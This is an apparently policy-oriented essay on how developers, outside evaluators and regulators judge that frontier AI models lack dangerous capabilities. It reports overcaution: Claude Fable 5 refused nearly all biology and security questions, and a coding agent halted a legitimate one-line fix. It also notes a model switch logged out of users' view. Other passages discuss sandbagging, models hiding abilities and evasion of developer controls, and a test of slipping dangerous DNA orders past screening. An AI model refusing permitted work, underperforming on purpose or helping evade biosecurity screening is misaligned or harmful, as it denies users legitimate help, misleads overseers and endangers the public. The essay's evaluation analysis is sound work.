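SecureBio could choose its own methods, and OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio also had a version unavailable to the public, with the biological safeguards removed from both the model and the system around it.

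The results showed no clear jump in biological ability. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Astra's scores rose by about three percentage points on virology troubleshooting and modestly on a test about human pathogens. They fell on molecular biology and on highly specialized questions. On a test of getting dangerous DNA orders past screening software, the version without safeguards scored 69.8%, down from 72.8% for its predecessor. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, it scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, in some cases beating the published baseline.

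SecureBio's review fits OpenAI's finding that the model was High but not Critical in biology, although SecureBio mostly compared the model with earlier models and with experts. A small change from GPT-6 Astra is reassuring only if OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra correctly.

SecureBio's knowledge scores also leave out every question the model refused, which implicitly assumes it would have done equally well on those. OpenAI's correction counts refusals as correct, which is slightly more cautious. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge questions to 90%, whereas SecureBio's method would have given about 86%.

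SecureBio considered its finding about the safeguards the most consequential. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test, while previous pre-release models had refused all of them. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user methods that work on the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

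This is the clearest case here of an outside test leading a developer to change a model before release. It worked because SecureBio tested early enough and the problem had a quick fix. A disagreement about whether the model was Critical would have been much harder to settle in the same few days.

OpenAI describes its use of outside testers in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. It has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It says these tests supplement the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. The outside teams provide evidence, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

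### Whether company reports support their claims

Most readers have only the company's own report, not a private supplement or a model without safeguards. In 2025 the website AI Lab Watch examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and judged that they mostly failed to justify their conclusions, because the companies rarely explained why a given score meant that a model was safe.

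In reporting on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The model did well on one of four sets of biology questions and matched or substantially beat experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results didn't warrant a High rating. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results from its biology and related tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without comparing them to human scores or saying what results would change its conclusion.

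On cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten two of them, so readers couldn't tell how close Claude Opus 4 had come to beating all three. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one set of laboratory questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. It reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold without repeating this warning.

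Some thresholds were hard to defend. AI Lab Watch said the threshold for Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition trial was absurd. According to Anthropic, the control group averaged 25% and the threshold was a 2.8-fold improvement, so a model that raised scores to 68% would have stayed below it. Claude Opus 4 users averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which suggests that it didn't treat the threshold as decisive.

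AI Lab Watch also criticized weak elicitation, citing the RE-Bench and Meta discrepancies among its examples, and said outsiders usually couldn't tell how bad the problem was. Anthropic's caveat about comparing its RE-Bench scores with METR's lacked the detail readers needed to judge how much of the gap it explained.

Company reports have improved on some of these points since then. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each biology test and explains where it came from, and Anthropic lists the weaknesses that determined its CB-2 findings. But explaining a threshold takes less work than elicitation, so companies can improve their explanations without improving their tests.

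Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that automatically graded question sets were the only biological risk evaluations whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually public. These sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies published too little about red-teaming and uplift trials, the methods that come closest to the real threat, to show what a given result meant.

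Companies' safety frameworks scored low in an outside review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54%.

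The part of the scoring closest to capability findings covers how companies analyze and evaluate risk. The median score was 17%, and combining every company's best practices would have produced only 39%, the lowest such score of the four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. Outsiders can't use such language to show that a company has broken its own rule. The language also doesn't specify how hard a company must try to elicit a capability before reporting that the model lacks it.

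Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in a company's framework, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. So a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. The scores date from before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviews of finished reports and nearly finished models can come too late to catch problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models' awareness of being tested weakens short outside evaluations. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

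In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators deep access and compared their role to that of supervisors embedded in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators with deep access can examine that information and report their conclusions to the public.

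OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The clearest difference between the two companies' terms is how far evaluators can look beyond an agreed list.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Amodei pledged ongoing access | Four months |
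| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes the lack of the veto that METR had sought since the spring. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

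The restrictions on Apollo's reports are more detailed at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main ones in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, but it may redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its constraints essential to the agreement.

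The attestation rule could matter a lot for a capability finding. An employee might tell an evaluator that a test had a broken scaffold, or that a colleague got a much higher score with a different prompt. The evaluator could rerun the test and publish the result if it had enough access, but otherwise the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

OpenAI's first assessments also weren't designed to check findings of "not crossed". They focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use:

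- Apollo is looking at whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
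- Goodfire is studying the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of this is indirectly relevant, because a model that could hide its intentions could also sandbag. But none of the four has the job of deciding whether OpenAI tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous capability before ruling it out.

Critics object that the program is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with his pledge of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. He reports that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's pledge and presents the program as meeting its commitments under an accord with the White House, which he finds plausible.

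Gyges (2026) also criticizes Anthropic's arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR employees from this work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to exclude in a small field.

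METR criticized the staff survey, which is some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can publish a disagreement but can't change a determination or delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of a Risk Report, but The Next Web noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic did include a review by Claude of that report's section on misalignment.

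Redactions also limited the evidence in METR's first results after the October announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is directly relevant to the threshold that the staff survey had addressed. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

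METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. In the spring, Anthropic could have blocked METR's whole review but removed nothing, so readers could follow every objection to the survey. In November, the reviewer was better informed, but readers could see far less of its reasoning.

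## What the law asks for and what a regulator could check

A regulator, unlike an outside reviewer, can have the power to demand evidence and to keep a model off the market. How much these powers help depends on what the law requires a developer to do before declaring that a model has not crossed a threshold.

Most of the laws now in force or about to take effect require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they don't require the developer to be right about what the model can do. If the framework calls for fifty attempts at a task in a chat window, the developer can comply fully by making all fifty and honestly reporting the failures, even if the model would succeed with a better scaffold. The EU also regulates the quality of the tests.

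### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Developers can sign a voluntary code to demonstrate compliance, though signing isn't conclusive proof. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's rules on safety and security.

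Signatories must define risk tiers, the Code's term for capability thresholds, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Every full assessment of the main risks therefore includes a finding that the model has not crossed at least one tier.

The Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize the risks that testers get too little out of the model and that it deceives them, for example by sandbagging. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users will probably have. In the terms used earlier, T has to cover A, the condition for a failed test to limit what an attacker could do. This is a demanding standard, but developers write the risk scenarios themselves, so a developer that considers only lone amateurs doesn't have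 to match more capable attackers.

The Code also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number or formula, so one developer could defend a margin of 4 points and another a margin of 16. Each would have to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.

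Evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computation for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that lower scores. Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, but SecureBio had about 15 to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second is for a developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but that developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. The developer must justify either exception to the AI Office, but not to the public. MCNAIR could not find an outside assessment supporting Anthropic's CB-2 finding. If Anthropic relied on an exception, it should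 explain which one in its report to the AI Office.

That document, the Model Report, must contain all relevant test results, an account of how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss an occasional fault. If a broken scaffold spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include no spoiled runs 59% of the time, compared with 4% for 30 samples.

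Developers normally deliver the report by the time they release the model, and can sometimes take 15 business days longer. The AI Office doesn't have to approve it before release. Developers must revise the report if something materially undermines their reasoning, such as further post-training, a larger inference budget or better evaluation methods. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed or another exception applies. The exception for unchanged capabilities is much narrower if a better scaffold built by outsiders counts as a change.

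After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find an elicitation gap that both the developer and the AI Office had missed.

Even so, misjudging a capability does not in itself breach the Code. If an outside party later doubles the model's score, the AI Office would have to assess whether the original elicitation was state of the art at the time.

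### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, gain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* describes how the European Commission can evaluate models. The Commission can request all the access that a developer's employees have, including access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which would stop the developer from learning what they were. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer has broken the rules. These powers go beyond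 METR's access at Anthropic because the developer has no right to withdraw them.

The AI Office appears to have used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had not publicly linked recalls to specific incidents before. By late November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have announced a capability evaluation of its own.

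*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. EU law may not have required any finding for Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never meant to release.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents within 15 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest developer that tested its model with a mediocre scaffold would probably have a good defense.

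New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue.

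Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could improve "not crossed" findings if the auditors read test logs and rerun some tests. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve a finding based on the fifty attempts in a chat window. An annual audit will also come too late for many releases. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in under three months.

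None of the three laws appears to set a standard for elicitation, or to penalize a developer simply for underestimating a model.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would give the government a more direct role, though none had become law by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

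Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would have to reach its own finding, and its tests would also give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. But the model would stay unreleased while the regulator asked for more evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see weak elicitation as it happened instead of having to infer it from a report. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer that misjudged a model's risk would have to pay even if it had tested carefully, but only after harm occurred, and the liability wouldn't obviously cover harm from an attacker's deliberate misuse. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect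 for 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do less to settle how good a developer's tests have to be.

### The four claims inside a finding

Food inspectors have a much easier job than AI regulators. To find out whether a restaurant has cooked its chicken enough, an inspector pushes a thermometer into the thickest part and compares the reading with a fixed limit, usually 165°F (74°C) in the United States. The inspector knows where to put the thermometer and can check its accuracy in ice water. Research on bacteria supports the limit, and cooked chicken doesn't become raw again.

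A "not crossed" finding needs something similar to each of these. Suppose a developer believes danger begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, sets its action level at 42%, and reports a score of 31%. Its finding depends on four claims: that the 31% score is accurate, that the elicitation was adequate, that 50% on these tasks marks the start of danger, and that later gains will stay within the margin.

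| Claim | What a regulator would need | Can it check this now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scores are accurate | Full logs, the tasks and grading code, computation for reruns | Mostly, for automated tests |
| The elicitation was adequate | A version without refusals, permission to fine-tune, a large token budget, skilled staff, a benchmark for adequate effort | It can find that the effort was too weak, but not certify that it was enough |
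| The tests track the threshold | The threat model, results from trials with people, specialists with access to secret information | Only roughly |
| Later gains stay within the margin | A stated margin, continued access to the model, repeated tests | Only afterwards |

With complete logs, a regulator could look for cheating, crashed scripts and grading errors, then rerun a sample of the tasks. AISI paid roughly $10 an attempt for hacking tasks, so even a small agency could afford the reruns. A regulator can't rerun a red-teaming session in the same way, but it could read the experts' original notes. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up messages to its staff, but a regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for the messages themselves.

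Elicitation is harder to check because a regulator's test can undermine the developer's finding but can't confirm it. If the regulator's team gets 55% from the same model on the same tasks, that casts serious doubt on the finding, but a score of 33% is only a second failed attempt to elicit the capability.

An agreed benchmark for adequate effort would help, but none exists yet. The EU Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, so the standard changes as the field advances. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is an attempt at more rigorous practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation with what the Code requires, and records details such as flexible token limits and repeated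 attempts. These comparisons can reveal that a developer did very little, but disclosing a method doesn't show that it was sufficient.

A regulator could start with quantities that researchers already know how to measure. It could require a curve of score against token budget, so that a developer couldn't stop testing while the score was still rising steeply. It could also measure how much of a password-locked model's hidden ability the developer's team recovers. A low recovery rate would be good grounds for rejecting the finding.

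A high rate wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might hide an ability better than the locked model does. This is no longer a remote possibility, since OpenAI lists subtly underperforming when instructed to as an example of what models may do even at the lowest of its three tiers for loss of control.

The third claim depends on judgment about the world outside the test. To check whether 50% on a set of hacking tasks marks the start of danger, a regulator would need to know what attackers lack and how much a model with that score would help them. Such help is hard to measure. The Active Site trial took more than a year to produce a wide interval for a few laboratory tasks. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. A government agency with the right clearances might therefore judge the test better than the developer could, but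 the AI Office may not have access to the classified information.

The developer also chooses what it has to measure. Martino Lena's main objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) is that the AI Office enforces rules against definitions it has little power over, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. The EU Code already requires signatories to keep records of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office may be able to see more of these choices than she suggests. Still, her proposal would let other people compare developers, and it might have made Anthropic's change to the definition of CB-2 easier to spot.

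The fourth claim is a forecast, so a regulator cannot verify it on the day of the finding, but it can check the developer's past forecasts. It could take a model that the developer cleared six months ago, rerun the same tests with the best current scaffolds, and compare the gain in score with the margin the developer allowed. If cleared models kept gaining 12 points where the developer had allowed for 8, the regulator would have good reason to require a larger margin next time. The Code's reference to the accuracy of earlier assessments gives the AI Office a basis for this.

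### How developers propose to comply

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI repeats that one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on capability, and promises "appropriate safety margins". The only example given is OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. This is useful, but it doesn't specify how much a model might improve after the test, and OpenAI doesn't promise to do it for every threshold.

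OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove it has. An evaluation can help rule this out only if the elicitation was adequate, so the regulator still has to check the second claim.

Some of OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside evaluators, while the Code requires outside evaluations unless an exception applies. OpenAI also lists further post-training, changes in use and serious incidents as reasons to update its report, but not larger inference budgets or better evaluation methods. These reasons are only examples in a public summary, and the full version the AI Office receives may be stricter.

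In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law, mainly for the US federal government to adopt. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Anthropic says a reader with only the public version of a report should be able to reach a conclusion about risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. Anthropic's own redactions in METR's November assessment show how hard this standard is to meet.

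Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do this work eventually.

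The proposal is more cautious about the agency's power to act. In one version, the agency could not seek remedies based on its own assessment of risk, but only for listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the risk was significant. Anthropic offers this restriction as one option for preventing government overreach, which is a reasonable concern when an official can stop a product over a disputed test. But the kind of error that matters most here is one where the developer and the evaluator both underestimate the model in the same way, and the agency might then have to leave their finding alone even if its own scientists disagreed.

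### Cost, secrecy and state capacity

Large developers can afford most of these checks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than 0.4% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered by New York's law. Delay is a more serious problem. Twenty business days of outside testing is a long time when a company releases a new flagship model every few months, and a company can release several models before a biological trial ends. The EU Code reduces the burden by simplifying some duties for smaller companies and letting developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

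Secrecy is a harder problem because a regulator needs versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and perhaps the weights, and a spy could steal any additional copy. The Commission therefore has to consider outside experts' security before appointing them. Developers also have to send the AI Office far more than they publish, so the public may have to trust the regulator much as it now trusts the developer. That is still an improvement if the regulator can find mistakes and has no financial interest in the release.

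It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough skilled people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, and other reports put the enforcement or safety team at 38 or about 40. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, so teams of that size at six developers would occupy the whole unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports plans for 40 new posts across two units of the office. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, criticizes the continued reliance on developers' own declarations for the most demanding duties and calls for the capacity to verify evaluation results.

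The AI Office can bring in outsiders to make up some of the shortfall. It has a scientific adviser for model testing and a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented it to experts in July (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

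Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists basic unanswered questions, including what evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact their findings.

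## Who should bear the burden of proof

A law can require developers to test their models and still leave everyone else to bear the risk when the results are unclear. "Burden of proof" covers three separate matters: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if it is inconclusive. A company that wants to sell a new drug must run the trials, and the drug normally stays off the market if the results are unclear. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce the evidence, and the defendant is acquitted if the jury has a reasonable doubt.

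The law Anthropic proposed in June 2026 could combine the two. The developer would have to produce the evidence, as a drug maker does. But in the version that stops the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, the developer could carry on if an evaluator with enough time and access still couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as significant.

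Few people dispute that developers should run tests, since they have the models and the computers. People disagree mostly about how much evidence is enough and what to do when there isn't enough.

### Assuming the capability is there

One view is that developers should have to show that a dangerous capability is absent, or else act as if the model had it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) bases its version on industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, a regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

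*Taking control* (2023) calls for a ban on AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. It objects that company policies built on dangerous-capability evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because development continues until a test detects the danger. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was closer to requiring evidence of safety than this criticism suggests. It allowed deployment only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

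The best argument for this view is that tests are poor at ruling out capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the priorities of more than 100 participants at a conference on AI safety, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who took part as individuals. It concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour." One example is a model that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. A developer that treats a capability as absent when testers can't rule it out is relying on an assumption.

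But the main objection to the rule rests on the same conclusion. If no test can show that a capability is absent, the rule would bind every model, including harmless ones, and a developer would gain nothing by testing carefully. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts don't know how to show affirmative safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors the approach but accepts that it may be hard to apply to general-purpose models, whose capabilities can interact in ways that depend on how people use them.

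The objection is weaker if the developer has to show that the risk is low rather than that the capability is absent. *Safety Cases* describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser considers it safe. Only the first requires showing that the capability is absent.

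Suppose that after testing, a model still has a 12% chance of having crossed a threshold, and that a model past the threshold would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if released without safeguards. The overall risk is 0.12%, which is 120 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000. The developer could meet the limit through better testing that lowers the 12% to 0.1%, which would take three more failed red-team campaigns of the quality Kaur describes, each fully independent of the others. It could also meet the limit by adding safeguards that prevent about 99.2% of the risk.

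Both routes are demanding, and the 1% is a guess that no capability test can check. A developer would probably struggle to defend a figure as small as 1 in 100,000 when its inputs are this uncertain. Engineers can partly estimate the risk of reactor core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI has no comparable record. A regulator might do better to ask for a looser limit that developers can support with evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an affirmative approach could encourage developers to release models in phases, which would let them gather some of that evidence while few people have access.

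### Asking for evidence of danger first

The opposing view is that costly restrictions need positive evidence of risk. Developers can cite results such as the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the lab even though the models had beaten most virologists on written questions. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that these tests alone don't support a strong argument that the risk is high either.

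Claude Fable 5 illustrates the downside of precaution in biology. Anthropic reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false alarms. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. A student asking about enzymes could therefore get an answer from a worse model, or no answer.

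Security workers have a similar complaint. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer, describes how Anthropic's coding agent found a flaw in the engineer's product that needed a one-line fix, but then its safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, provide identity documents and give up any exemption from data retention. The engineer points out that criminals can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models also slow down security teams responding to an attack in progress. One engineer's experience can't establish how common the problem is, and Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, which sells incident response services. But an hour's delay could plausibly do harm when an attacker is already inside a network.

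Anthropic charges users for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model produces any output, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It does this only in the categories where false alarms were rarest as of September 2026, but a biologist with a harmless question may still have to pay for a refusal.

Precautions can also make it harder for outsiders to gather the evidence needed to establish even a lower bound on a model's capabilities. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work visible to users and had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's coding agent recorded the switch to an older model only in a separate log, which outside evaluators had to search to learn which model had answered. Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a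 benchmark of long tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.

These problems are a good argument against crude filters, but less clearly one against precaution. Anthropic later cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% without changing its formal finding. A faster exemption process would also have helped the engineer, regardless of the rule for doubtful evidence.

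The more serious objection is that positive evidence may arrive only after harm. Song and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared. Wasil and colleagues cite Richard Feynman's reflections on the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that the safe return of those flights did not guarantee the safety of the next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* cites attempted misuse in its title as a reason for safeguards. An attempt shows that somebody wants to cause harm, but not that the model could have given them enough help.

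The objection is more serious for biology than for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, testers can let a model carry out a real attack on a computer they own, which is how OpenAI got its evidence about GPT-6 Astra without hurting anyone. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a pathogen, so a developer that waits for direct proof of a biological capability may be waiting for an attack. Requiring positive evidence is therefore easier to defend for hacking than for biology, provided that developers test hard enough to find it.

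### When safeguards are worth their cost

A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the expected loss they would avert if the model has crossed the threshold, and p the probability that it has. Adding the safeguards costs C. Going without them has an expected cost of p × L. The safeguards are therefore worth adopting when

p > C / L

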